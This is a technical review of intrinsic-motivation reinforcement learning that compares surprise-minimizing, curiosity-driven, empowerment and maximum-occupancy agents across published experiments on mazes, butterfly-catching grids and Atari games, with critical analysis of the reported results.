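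In the alarm environment, the agent gives up control in order to learn. It inspects the machine even though doing so permanently turns off the digits on the display, which are the only thing it can influence.

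## Agents that combine the two rewards or switch between them

Some researchers have tried to build one agent that both explores its surroundings and calms them, partly because each reward suits either eventful or uneventful environments, but not both, and a designer may not know in advance which the agent will face. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that does the same chores every day but may one day have to put out a fire.

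Simply adding the two rewards doesn't help if both use the same model of states. With weights $a$ and $b$, the sum is

$$-a\log p(s) + b\log p(s) = -(a-b)\log p(s).$$

This rewards surprise if $a$ is larger and familiarity if $b$ is larger, and it is zero if they are equal. Berseth and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a curiosity bonus that measures surprise about transitions instead of states. Later designs apply the two rewards at different times or use a reward whose effect changes as the agent learns.

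### Two players in one body

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, give one agent two policies that take turns choosing its actions. Both are scored with a density model like SMiRL's, which starts empty in each episode. A round works as follows:

1. The Explore policy acts for a fixed number of steps, such as 32.
2. The Control policy acts for a fixed number of steps. During the second half of its turn, it gets the reward $\log p(o_t)$ for each observation $o_t$.
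3. The Explore policy gets minus the Control policy's total, as a single reward on the last step of its own turn.

The two policies therefore play a game over one quantity:

$$\max_{\pi^E}\min_{\pi^C}\; -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{Control's turn}} \log p(o_t)\Big].$$

Explore is not rewarded for what the agent observes during Explore's own turn, so it gains little by leaving the agent in front of a noisy television that Control can easily get away from. If a quiet room is ten steps away, Control will walk there before its score starts counting. Explore does better to leave the agent somewhere that is hard to escape, and Control then has to learn how to get back. Explore can also make a static environment unstable for Control, so Control has something to learn even where a lone surprise-minimizer would stand still.

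Fickinger and colleagues prove that the game leads to exploration under certain assumptions. They consider environments in which each observation can come from only one hidden state, though one state may produce many observations. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

$$H(o) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[H(o \mid s)\big] + H(s).$$

The first part is the noise within states and the second is the variety of states visited. An agent that maximizes the sum and can divide its time freely should spend time in each state in proportion to $e^{h}$, where $h$ is that state's noise in nats. For example, if one room has a television with eight equally likely images and nine other rooms are quiet, the agent should spend 8/17 of its time, about 47%, with the television. If the screen has 100 pixels that flicker independently, it should spend practically all its time there. (Fickinger and colleagues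 present this as an account of RND. It fits an agent that literally maximizes observation entropy better, since RND's bonus fades for images it has already trained on.)

In the game, Control removes the first part. Fickinger and colleagues call the least noisy states dark rooms, and assume that the agent can get from any state to some dark room, and back, in exactly $T$ steps. Control then ends its turn in a dark room, whatever Explore does. All dark rooms are equally noisy, so Explore can raise the entropy only by making Control end up in different ones. If some state were more than $T$ steps from everywhere the agent went, Explore could gain by leaving the agent there, because Control would have to use a new dark room. So at the optimum, every state is within $T$ steps of one the agent visits.

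The theorem assumes that there are dark rooms throughout the environment and that Explore can bring the agent to any state before Control takes over. In practice, Explore has a limited number of steps and starts from wherever Control left the agent.

### Locking the door

One experiment shows how the competition can produce behavior that neither policy would learn alone. The environment has a dark room and a noisy room full of randomly changing objects, connected by a door whose position changes each episode. The agent starts in the noisy room. Control acts for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for 32 again.

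At first, Control learned to find the door and go into the dark room. Explore then learned to return to the noisy room and go as far from the door as possible, so that Control couldn't get back before its scoring began. Control responded by using its first turn to lock the agent inside the dark room with a key. A SMiRL agent could learn to walk into the dark room, but it has no reason to lock the door because nothing will take it out again.

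In a similar environment, a switch stopped the flashing lights. Neither RND nor asymmetric self-play, in which one policy tries to reproduce what another has done, learned to press it. SMiRL and Adversarial Surprise pressed it about equally often. When Fickinger and colleagues reset the density model after each round instead of each episode, Adversarial Surprise pressed it more often than SMiRL.

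In mazes with four rooms, some dark and some with flashing lights, Adversarial Surprise visited every room during training and more rooms per episode than the other methods. SMiRL stayed in the empty rooms. Adversarial Surprise also scored highest in three of four Atari games in which the agents trained without the score. SMiRL's best game was Freeway, which Fickinger and colleagues attribute to the similarity between avoiding surprise and avoiding cars. However, Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimizer scored zero in the original Freeway. The two studies used the same kind of reward but different learning algorithms and image sizes, so results for a single game may depend heavily on such details.

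The reported scores are also too favorable. Fickinger and colleagues ran each method six times and compared the best three runs to measure best-case performance. If scores across runs follow a bell curve, the best three of six average about 0.7 standard deviations above the true average. They did this for every method, but it helps methods with highly variable results the most.

### Two sets of skills in one network

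Zhao and colleagues consider adversarial training hard to get right, and their method, MOSS (mixture of surprises), uses a single policy. The policy receives the state and a list of 64 numbers that changes every 50 steps. Each list can produce a different behavior, which they call a skill. Lists of numbers between 0 and 1 are used for skills that raise surprise, and those between −1 and 0 for skills that lower it.

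The agent uses surprise-raising skills in the first half of each episode and surprise-lowering skills in the second half. Its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \phantom{-}\log(1+\bar d) & \text{in the first half,}\\ -\log(1+\bar d) & \text{in the second half,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between the transition the agent just made and the most similar transitions in its stored experience. The program measures these distances between learned summaries of the states. If similar transitions are common, $\bar d$ is close to zero and so is the reward. If $\bar d$ is 3, the reward is 1.39 in the first half and −1.39 in the second. Without the second half, the method would be CIC (contrastive intrinsic control), an earlier method that only seeks surprise.

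Zhao and colleagues trained simulated robots without any task reward for 2 million steps, then trained them on a task with its reward for 100,000 steps. They tested four tasks on each of three robots, with 12 runs per task. On their main measure, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, MOSS did 6% better than CIC. Nearly all the improvement came from the four-legged robot. The table compares MOSS with CIC and with RND, which rewards only novelty.

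| Four-legged robot's task | CIC | RND | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 541 | 681 | 674 |
| Run | 376 | 455 | 485 |
| Stand | 717 | 875 | 911 |
| Walk | 460 | 581 | 635 |

RND did nearly as well as MOSS here without any surprise-lowering skills, although it was well behind both of the others on the two-legged robot. MOSS did better than both Adversarial Surprise policies on 11 of the 12 tasks. These robots operate in predictable surroundings, where Adversarial Surprise is not expected to have an advantage.

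The surprise-lowering skills themselves weren't much use. Before any practice with the task reward, they scored 45 on the four-legged running task, while the surprise-raising skills scored 370. In a still environment, a robot can lower its surprise by doing almost nothing. The surprise-raising skills also beat CIC's score of 248, so training the two kinds of skills together may have helped indirectly. On the two-legged running task, however, MOSS scored lower than CIC, 58 to 79.

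The results with noise more directly support combining the rewards. When Zhao and colleagues added random noise to about 30% of the two-legged robot's actions, CIC's performance dropped but MOSS's hardly changed. In two Doom games with enemies, MOSS outscored a version that only lowers surprise, by 510 to 462 in DefendTheLine and 63,497 to 51,793 in TakeCover. Zhao and colleagues also tried using the same lists of numbers for both halves, so that the policy couldn't tell which reward applied. That agent performed poorly, which is consistent with the two rewards cancelling when added together.

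MOSS switches from seeking surprise to reducing it halfway through the episode, regardless of what is happening. Zhao and colleagues tested a variant that chooses when to switch based on how much the estimated values of different skills vary. It switches when this variation has grown by more than 10% since the last check for the kind of skill not in use. On the four-legged robot, this raised the walking score from 635 to 758 but lowered the standing score from 911 to 869. The threshold had to be tuned for each robot.

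### Letting a bandit choose the direction

Hugessen and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose between the two rewards based on the agent's experience. Before each episode, the algorithm picks either maximizing or minimizing surprise, and the agent trains on that reward until the episode ends. To choose, the algorithm keeps an average payoff for each option, adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried, and picks the one with the higher total. The policy receives the choice as an input, along with the parameters of the density model.

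The bandit needs its own payout, and the researchers didn't want to use the task score. They first measure the state entropy of a random policy, $H_{\text{rand}}$. At the end of an episode with state entropy $H$, the payout is

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|.$$

This is the size of the entropy gap as a fraction of the random policy's entropy. They argue that a random policy can't control entropy because it doesn't respond to what it observes, so an agent whose entropy differs greatly from the random policy's must be exerting control. Because of the absolute value, a large increase in entropy counts as much as a large decrease.

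They designed two simple environments to favor opposite rewards. In Maze, only the agent moves, and it has to find a goal. In Butterflies, the agent catches randomly moving butterflies by touching them. Both environments have a small map of 10 by 10 squares and a large one of 32 by 32. Episodes last 100 steps on the small maps, and on the large ones they last 250 steps in Maze and 500 in Butterflies. They ran each method five times, for 10 million steps per run.

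| Environment | Surprise-minimizer | Surprise-maximizer | What the bandit chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, both sizes | Stood still | Reached the goal | Maximizing, so the agent reached the goal |
| Butterflies, small | Caught most of the butterflies | Avoided them | Maximizing, so the agent avoided them |
| Butterflies, large | Caught butterflies | Avoided them | Minimizing, so the agent caught more than half |

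The density model works like SMiRL's for Tetris, with a separate set of squares for each type of object, which helps explain why the minimizer chases butterflies. A butterfly that spends two steps on each of 50 squares during a 100-step episode adds about 7.1 bits to the state entropy. If the agent catches it after ten steps on ten different squares, it adds only 0.8 bits, a saving of 6.3. The agent adds about 7.1 bits by moving over 50 squares itself and none by standing still, so chasing is worthwhile if it leads to two or more early catches. In the maze there is nothing to catch, so the agent should stand still.

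The maximizer has the opposite incentives. It explores the maze because its own movement is the only source of variety there, but it does not catch the butterflies because free ones create more variety than caught ones.

### Why the bandit avoids a crowd of butterflies

On the small Butterflies map, the bandit chose the reward that made the agent worse at the task. This happened because the random policy already caught most of the butterflies by bumping into them. An agent that tried to catch them could lower the entropy only a little further, whereas one that avoided them could raise it a lot.

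Suppose there are ten butterflies and the entropy is proportional to the number that stay free. The table gives invented numbers for a crowded map and a sparse one.

| | Crowded map | Sparse map |
|---|---|---|
| Free butterflies with a random policy | 2 | 9 |
| Free butterflies with the minimizer | 0 | 3 |
| Free butterflies with the maximizer | 8 | 10 |
| Payout for minimizing | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Payout for maximizing | 3.00 | 0.11 |

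Hugessen and colleagues varied the density of butterflies on the large map. At high densities, the bandit chose to maximize entropy and the agent avoided butterflies. At very low density, the bandit chose to minimize entropy and the agent caught almost all of them. In between, the agent switched between the two rewards, since both changed the entropy by about the same amount.

The small map shows a flaw in the argument for the payout. A random policy doesn't respond to what it observes, but it can still lower entropy by accident. The payout therefore measures how much an agent's entropy differs from a random policy's, which isn't the same as how much useful control the agent has. Hugessen and colleagues write that their agent achieved high task rewards in all of the simple environments, matching or beating an agent trained on the task, but their results on the small Butterflies map contradict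 this.

The same feedback works less well in games that weren't designed to test entropy. In the simplified Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, skilled and random play have about the same state entropy. The bandit still chose whichever reward changed the entropy more, but skilled play would have given it feedback near zero, so the feedback steers the agent away from playing well. The method did much better in the simplified Freeway and Breakout, where it scored about as well as the agent trained on the game score.

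In the original Freeway, the adaptive agent scored slightly higher than the agent that always maximized surprise. Hugessen and colleagues suggest that mixing the two rewards can produce behavior that neither produces alone, but their five runs in one game are only weak evidence for this.

Because the bandit chooses only once per episode, it can't respond to a fire that starts halfway through. It also averages feedback from all of training, while the agent keeps getting better at pursuing both rewards. If the agent is slow to learn to pursue one reward, that reward may look bad at first for this reason alone, although the bonus for rarely tried options makes the bandit keep testing it.

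### One reward for both directions

Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that an agent doesn't need two rewards. They object that switching between rewards gives the learning algorithm a moving target. This criticism applies less to the previous two methods than it may seem, because the policy in each receives an input that reveals the current direction. Their own method, PRIME, published in July 2026, rewards an action by

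$$U(s,a) = I(\theta;S') - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(S' \mid \theta)\big].$$

The first term is the information gain, which also appears in expected free energy. The second is a penalty for noise, which the researchers added.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value they used, the wall, television and lever from the first section give these rewards:

| Choice | Information gain | Remaining noise | Reward |
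|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Television | 0 bits | 3 bits | −1.5 |
| Lever, first pull | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Lever, every later pull | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The agent pulls the lever, learns which colour the lamp is, and then avoids the television. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe this as surprise minimization that emerges once there is nothing left to learn. It is limited, because the penalty applies to unpredictable transitions and not to variety. After learning, a robot that patrols eight rooms in a fixed order incurs no penalty, and an agent in a dark room earns no more reward than one in any other predictable place.

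The penalty can also make the agent stop learning too early. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, the first pull brings 0.53 bits of information and leaves 0.47 bits of noise, for a reward of about 0.30. The second brings only 0.21 bits of information, for a reward of about −0.02, so the agent goes to the wall after one pull, while its chance of being wrong about the lamp is still 10%. PRIME reduces the penalty where the next few steps are expected to bring something new, which helps in some such cases.

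An agent can't compute these quantities exactly, and the version that Furutanpey and Dustdar tested is quite different from the formula. They planned to estimate information gain from disagreement among several networks that predict future returns, but the networks soon agreed almost perfectly, and the signal shrank to about $10^{-7}$. The reward instead uses a count $N$ of how often the agent has taken the same action in the same situation:

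$$V = 0.405\,\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}\right).$$

This gives 0.235 for an action the agent has never tried in that situation, and 0.004 after 99 tries. So in practice PRIME rewards novelty, minus a penalty for noise. The program updates the definition of the reward only once every 1,000 steps, to give the learning algorithm a fixed target.

### PRIME on the same two tasks

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on their own 10-by-10 versions of Maze and Butterflies. The Butterflies map had six butterflies, which did not come back once caught. They ran each method 15 times, for 250,000 steps per run in Butterflies and 200,000 in Maze. Catches per episode are averaged over all of training. The peaks are each run's highest average over 20 consecutive episodes, averaged across runs.

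| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Peak catches | Peak share of maze episodes that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | not reported | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement among models | 1.72 | 2.99 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 5.66 | 0.93 |

SMiRL and the disagreement method each did well on at most one task. SMiRL's catches were unimpressive even in the environment that was supposed to suit it, since an agent that goes to the middle of the map and stays there catches 2.45 butterflies. SMiRL was also trained for only one-fortieth as long as in Hugessen and colleagues' experiment. The two small maps can't be equally difficult, because a random agent caught most of the butterflies in one study and only 38% in the other.

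PRIME caught 0.21 more butterflies per episode than RND (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.28), but it did worse in the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar chose PRIME's settings with both environments in mind and left the other methods at their published settings, so PRIME's small advantage in Butterflies may be partly due to tuning.

The peaks also make the maze results look better than they are. An agent that steadily reached the goal in half of its episodes would, by luck alone, have a success rate of a little over 0.8 in its best stretch of 20 episodes during a 2,000-episode run. PRIME's success rate had fallen to 0.04 by the end of training. Success rates also collapsed with the other intrinsic rewards, while 14 of the 15 agents trained on the task reward were still reaching the goal every time.

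Furutanpey and Dustdar expected the collapse, because the novelty reward fades as the agent learns the maze. They suggest saving the agent at its peak and then training it on a task. But finding the peak requires measuring success at the task, which an agent without a task reward can't do itself.

### What it means that RND succeeds at both

RND has no surprise-minimizing part and no switch, but it solved the maze and came close to PRIME in Butterflies, so the two tasks don't show that an agent needs to combine the rewards. The maze was supposed to suit curiosity, and Butterflies surprise minimization. This holds for Hugessen and colleagues' maximizer, whose density model resets in each episode, so free butterflies remain a good source of surprise. RND's novelty bonus depends on everything it has seen in training. A map with only one butterfly left may stay novel to RND for a long time, because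 the agent has to catch the other five to see it.

PRIME's results have a similar explanation, which is easier to see because its count is so simple. The count treats two situations as the same if the agent is on the same square, takes the same action and has the same number of butterflies left. Each catch changes the number of butterflies left, so every square becomes new again. If the agent has tried an action 99 times on a square with six butterflies left, the bonus for it there is 0.004. After its first ever catch, the bonus for the same action on the same square is 0.235. Furutanpey and Dustdar confirm that this novelty from a depleted map was the agent's main drive. Burda and colleagues gave much the same explanation for curious agents' success in video games, where progress brings new scenes.

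PRIME's noise penalty gave the agent little reason to catch butterflies. Under the original formula, the penalty would have been large. A butterfly that moves in one of four directions or stays put with equal probability adds 2.32 bits of noise per step, so six free ones would reduce the reward by about 7 per step. But PRIME estimates noise from the variance of learned features, and late in training this estimate was only about 0.0023. The resulting penalty averaged at most 0.002, less than half the average novelty bonus at that stage. PRIME's allowance for upcoming novelty then cancelled the penalty entirely in 70% of training batches. The agent caught butterflies for novelty, so this result is poor evidence that surprise minimization emerges from the reward.

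The choice of what to count also gave the agent a strong hint, because the number of butterflies left is almost the score itself. The researchers left the butterflies' positions out of the count because the agent can learn nothing from their random movement. That is reasonable, but it means a person decided in advance which part of the environment was noise. An agent that had to make this distinction from camera images would face the problem that the curiosity methods of the previous two sections tried to solve. The experiments that remove parts of PRIME test the number of networks and the allowance for upcoming novelty, but they keep the number of butterflies in the count.

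A better test would include noise that never runs out, such as butterflies that reappear after the agent catches them. RND would then keep earning reward for watching them if each arrangement looked new, and PRIME would have to rely on its penalty. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that their environments don't test whether the agent avoids noise. They leave that test and a direct comparison of PRIME with the bandit and mixture agents for later work.

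## Whether either reward leads an agent to control its environment

Surprise-minimizers catch butterflies because free ones are hard to predict, while PRIME caught them because a map with fewer butterflies was new to it. Whether catching them amounts to controlling the environment depends on what control means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### Holding steady, being able to change, keeping options open

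An agent can control something by holding it steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. We can test for this by comparing how much the thing varies when the agent acts with how much it would vary if the agent did nothing, since some things stay steady without being controlled.

An agent can also be able to change something, whether or not it does. Empowerment measures this ability. In the usual definition, which Viteri and colleagues adopt, an agent in state $s$ picks $n$ actions in advance and looks only at the observation $O_n$ that follows the last one:

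$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n \mid s).$$

The mutual information $I$ is how much the observation reveals about which actions the agent picked, and the maximum is over all the ways of picking them. Empowerment is 3 bits if eight buttons each bring up a different image, and zero if the agent's actions don't affect what it observes.

The display in the alarm environment is a small example of empowerment. Two buttons set the digit to 0 or 1, and a coin toss sets the colour. If the agent picks a button at random, four outcomes are equally likely, which is 2 bits of entropy. Knowing which button was pressed leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, about the colour. Empowerment is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit, so the random colour adds surprise but no influence. If the buttons set the wrong digit one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

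*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) distinguishes having many options from using them. An agent that always presses the same button still has 1 bit of potential empowerment, but its realized empowerment, computed from the actions it takes, is zero.

The remaining sense of control is keeping options open by avoiding actions that would cut off later choices. A prisoner in a cell full of light switches has plenty of influence over the next few observations but very few options in the long run.

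### A butterfly, a maze and a remote control

The three senses give different answers in cases that this report has already described.

| What the agent does | Does it hold something steady? | Can it still change things? | Are its options open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a butterfly | Yes | Not that butterfly | One fewer than before |
| Stands still in a static maze | No, the maze would stay the same anyway | Yes, by walking | Yes, but it uses none of them |
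| Keeps pressing a remote control that brings up random images | No | Only slightly | Yes |

Just before the catch, the agent can decide whether the butterfly stays free, which gives it up to 1 bit of influence. It loses that influence once it catches the butterfly. Fickinger and colleagues' agent also lost influence, on a larger scale, when it locked itself in a dark room. Holding things steady can therefore reduce an agent's control in the other two senses.

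Hugessen and colleagues measure control by how far an agent's state entropy differs from that of a random policy. By this measure, the motionless agent in the maze has a little control, but it would have none if the baseline were a policy of doing nothing.

For the remote control, suppose each press shows one of eight images at random, possibly the same one again, and the picture stays if the agent doesn't press. Each press brings 3 bits of surprise. But the agent can only choose whether to press, and one press in eight leaves the picture the same, so its empowerment is about 0.72 bits. An ordinary remote with a button for each image gives 3 bits of empowerment and, once the agent has learned the buttons, no surprise. A prediction-error agent would therefore choose the random remote and an empowerment agent the ordinary one.

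### From avoiding surprise to controlling its source

Berseth and colleagues argue that a surprise-minimizer will learn to control an unstable environment. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Disturbances reach the agent's sensors, and the reward counts them as surprising.
2. The agent can affect their source.
3. Affecting the source costs less surprise than withdrawing, looking away or altering the input.
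4. The agent's horizon is long enough for the savings to repay the surprise of getting there.
5. Training finds the policy.

If all five hold, the trained agent will act on the source and hold steady whatever its reward measures, as SMiRL did in Tetris.

The third and fourth premises interact. Suppose a machine in a room is noisy or silent at random, which causes the agent 1 bit of surprise per step. Repairing it causes 12 bits and ends the noise. Walking to the next room causes 4 bits, but some noise comes through the wall and adds 0.1 bits per step. Over $T$ steps, the total surprise is $T$ for staying, $4 + 0.1T$ for leaving and 12 for repairing. To minimize the total, the agent should stay if four or fewer steps remain, leave if between five and 79 remain, and repair the machine if more than 80 remain. If the wall were soundproof, the agent should never repair the machine, however long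 the episode.

Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, the noise through the wall adds up to about 10 bits, which brings the total surprise from leaving to 14 bits, so the agent repairs the machine. With a factor of 0.98, the noise adds up to 5 bits, and the agent leaves. Two agents with the same reward in the same building can therefore differ in whether they control their environment because of the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

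Most of the failures described so far break one of the premises:

| Failure | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| The surprise-minimizer stands still in a static maze | 1: nothing disturbs it |
| It scores zero in the original Freeway | 2: it can't stop the cars |
| SMiRL agents hide from moving particles | 3: looking away costs less |
| A prediction-seeking agent sets its delusion box to show only zeros | 3: altering the input costs less |
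| An agent leaves a window open with few steps remaining | 4: the savings come too late |
| SMiRL alone doesn't learn a good walking gait on the treadmill | 5: training doesn't find it |

HauntedHouse also belongs under the fifth premise. In the published paper, Berseth and colleagues report that SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the safe room, and that the agent found better ways to reduce surprise once they added a bonus for rarely visited states. So the best-known example of a surprise-minimizer deliberately going through surprising states depended partly on a curiosity reward.

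The third premise seems the hardest to guarantee, since an agent usually has many ways to avoid a disturbance and few ways to stop it. Rhinehart and colleagues made the premise easier to satisfy by scoring the agent's beliefs about its whole environment, so that looking away from a disturbance is less useful. But the designer then has to decide what the environment includes.

### Curiosity and control as a means

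A curious agent controls its environment to make further observations. It will learn to open a door if there is something behind it that the agent can't yet predict, if opening the door is the only way in, and if nothing easier gives as much reward. The random remote control breaks the last condition because it offers an easier reward. The agent must also find the necessary actions during training, which it did not do at the pit in Super Mario Bros.

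Even an agent that has learned to control its environment may stop doing so when it has nothing left to learn. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) simulates what different agents do then, in program-generated mazes of 100 states where corridors connect four rooms of 16 states each. In the mixed version, 50 one-way connections lead into a "sink" room from elsewhere, and 50 lead out of a "source" room to distant places. Actions in a "stochastic" room have partly random results, and the fourth room has no special properties. The agents kept a table of estimated transition probabilities and used it to plan.

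| Reward | While learning | With a perfect model of the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Soon spreads its time almost evenly | Still spreads its time almost evenly |
| Surprise | Explores, then spends much of its time in the stochastic room | Stays mostly in the stochastic room |
| Information gain | Explores widely | Moves at random, so it is mostly in the sink room |
| Empowerment | Stays in places it knows, usually the sink room | Spends most of its time in the source room |

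The empowerment agent fails to explore because its model at first gives every state the same probability of coming next, whatever the agent does. Untried actions therefore have the same predicted outcomes, and the agent computes that it has no influence in unknown places. Gruaz and colleagues point out that most research on empowerment assumes the agent already knows how its environment works.

So curiosity can provide the knowledge that control requires. In another test, a task reward appeared after 2,000 steps, and the agent was told its location and had to use its model to get there. Agents that had explored for information gain did best. When the reward appeared unannounced, agents exploring for novelty did best because they were still visiting everything. A mixture of three parts information gain to one part novelty came close to the best result in both tests, across 135 types of maze.

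An agent that has finished exploring may therefore be able to control its environment well but have no reason to. We can learn less about surprise minimization from the study, because it included no surprise-minimizing agent and nothing happened in the mazes unless the agent moved.

### Games that already reward order or novelty

One objection to the evidence for both rewards is that games such as Tetris and Super Mario Bros. did much of the work, because they already reward order or novelty. Berseth and colleagues' own measurements support this. They compared the state entropy of the SMiRL agent and the RND agent with that of a random policy in their three games and six Atari games:

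| Game | SMiRL minus random | RND minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover | −7.3 | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| Assault | −56.9 | 11.3 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | −10.2 | 1.9 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | −23.1 | 20.4 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | 5.8 | −5.5 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

They treat a strongly negative sum as the sign of an unstable environment. By this measure, all three of their own games are unstable, but only two of the six Atari games clearly are. They expect SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

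The sum of the two agents' entropy changes is a poor measure of control because large effects in opposite directions cancel. The sums for River Raid and Gravitar are both near zero. In Gravitar, however, one agent lowered the entropy by 26.5 and the other raised it by 30.8, so an agent can change it substantially in either direction. In River Raid, the surprise-minimizer ended up with more entropy than the random policy and the novelty-seeker with less, the opposite of what their rewards encourage.

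The objection weakens the claim that these rewards produce useful behavior in general, but it does not affect the argument from the five premises. Tetris and Doom satisfy the premises, and the agents learned control in both. It is unknown how often the premises hold in environments that nobody designed or selected. Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is full of disturbances, but this supports only the first premise.

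### How much influence trained agents have

Matusch and colleagues computed input entropy, information gain and empowerment from recordings of agents that had already finished playing, so they could compare the measures without training a new agent for each. They recorded seven agents in Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, for 100 million steps each, and five agents in the 3D game Minecraft, for 12 million. The agents included one that never acted, one that acted at random, one trained on the score, and ICM and RND agents trained with and without the score, though Minecraft had no ICM agents. To make counting possible, they shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness.

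Over all 26 combinations of agent and game, the measures correlated with similarity to human players and with the score as follows:

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be better than scores for building agents that behave like people. But they measure human similarity by how much the set of images an agent sees overlaps with the set human players see. An agent that sees more images has more chances to overlap, which probably explains part of the high correlation between human similarity and input entropy. The agent that never acted also scored at or near the bottom on every measure, which tends to raise all the correlations.

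Their data also bear on whether curiosity increases control. The next table gives realized one-step empowerment, in nats, for agents that acted at random, agents trained only on curiosity and agents trained only on the score.

| Game | Random | ICM | RND | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
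| Minecraft | 0.08 | not tested | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Training on curiosity raised empowerment above the random agent's level in Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft, made little difference in Breakout and lowered it in Seaquest. Agents with more empowerment were not consistently more successful. In Montezuma's Revenge, the ICM agent had the most empowerment but scored nothing, while the highest-scoring agent had hardly more empowerment than the random agent.

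These estimates are rough. Realized empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the agent's own actions, so the measure favors random agents over those that have settled on one good action. The estimates are also unreliable where images rarely repeat. RND's input entropy in Seaquest was 17.0 nats, the entropy of about 24 million equally common images, so a typical image appeared only about four times. An image that appears once adds nothing to the estimate, however much influence the agent had there.

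### Rewarding the options themselves

If an agent should keep its options open, a designer can reward it for that directly. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, call this the maximum occupancy principle. The agent maximizes

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\alpha\,H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S' \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

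where $H(A \mid s_t)$ is the entropy of its own choice of action and $H(S' \mid s_t,a_t)$ is the entropy of what happens next. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. With $\beta = 0$, the agent values only its freedom to act in varied ways.

This can make an agent look purposeful. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. A room where nine actions are always available is worth $\ln 9 / 0.01$, or about 220, and a room with five actions is worth about 161. If the larger room lies at the end of a corridor where the agent can only walk forward for 20 steps, it is worth about 180 from the entrance, so the agent almost always takes the corridor, giving up all choice for 20 steps to have more choice later. With a 40-step corridor, the larger room is worth only 147, and the agent chooses the smaller one. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*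 (2025) likewise attributes the agents' apparent goals to this long-term value, which counteracts the pull toward maximum variety at every step.

A state from which the agent can never act again is worth zero, so the agent avoids death without any reward for living. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, where the agent loses a unit of energy per step and can't move once it runs out. With $\beta = 0$, the agent wandered through all four rooms but went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food mostly stayed near one source, and a random walker died early.

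In another grid, a cat chased the agent, which could hide in a home that the cat couldn't enter. The agent learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then eat the food the cat had been near. The agent went clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, while an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. When balancing a pole on a cart, the first agent kept swinging the pole from side to side, while the one rewarded for staying alive held it nearly upright.

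Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared their agent with agents that maximize empowerment or minimize expected free energy. In the four rooms, the empowerment agent moved back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach the most places. The expected-free-energy agent also stayed in a small area. The researchers prove that, in a deterministic environment with an unlimited discounted future, the expected-free-energy agent is equivalent to one rewarded 1 for every step it stays alive. Both agents, the first rewarded for being able to change things and the second for staying in preferred states, controlled what they needed and did little else.

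In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), two food sources in opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid fill and empty at random, and the agent can see whether a source has food only by standing on it. The occupancy agents moved between the sources, while the active-inference and empowerment agents mostly stayed around one, which offered food, information and influence. Moreno-Bote helped develop the occupancy principle, so these comparisons aren't independent tests of it.

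The occupancy reward also has a noisy-TV problem when $\beta$ is above zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that the agent moved at random whatever action it chose there. A larger $\beta$ drew the agent into the room, while a discount factor closer to 1 kept it out, because the agent couldn't reliably reach food from there. In Gruaz and colleagues' mazes, occupancy agents didn't need food, and they behaved much like surprise-seekers, spending their time in the stochastic room. The occupancy reward also doesn't increase when the agent learns. In a five-state example by Viteri and colleagues, every optimal policy under this reward takes the one informative action only a third of the time.

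### Other agents as a source of surprise

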